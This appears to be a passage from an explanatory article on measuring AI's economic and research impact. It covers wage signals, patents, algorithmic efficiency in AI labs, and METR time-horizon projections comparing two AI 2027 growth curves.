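Pay is a weak test of whether AI is doing a job, because if copywriters lost their jobs and retrained as nurses, nurses' pay could fall without AI doing any nursing. AI Frontiers therefore looks for changes faster than retraining could explain. Patents and drug approvals are slow measures of research, since a discovery may not appear in either for a long time. The article finds no clear acceleration in these figures and judges that the evidence favoured the sceptics as of May 2026, but most explosive-growth models wouldn't yet predict a visible change in them.

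The difference should appear earlier in research inside AI laboratories. If AI is becoming a good substitute for researchers, algorithmic efficiency should improve faster even when staff and experimental compute grow at their usual rates. If efficiency doesn't improve faster, either AI is adding less research labour than the laboratories believe, or a shortage of compute is cancelling the benefit.

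The time horizon is easier for outsiders to follow. From a starting horizon of 15 minutes, the two *AI 2027* curves give 1.6 and 1.9 hours after one year, a difference too small to measure reliably. After two years they give 10 and 38 hours. After three years the first gives 64 hours and the second almost five years of full-time work. METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring horizons above 16 hours, so it will need longer tasks to tell the two curves apart.
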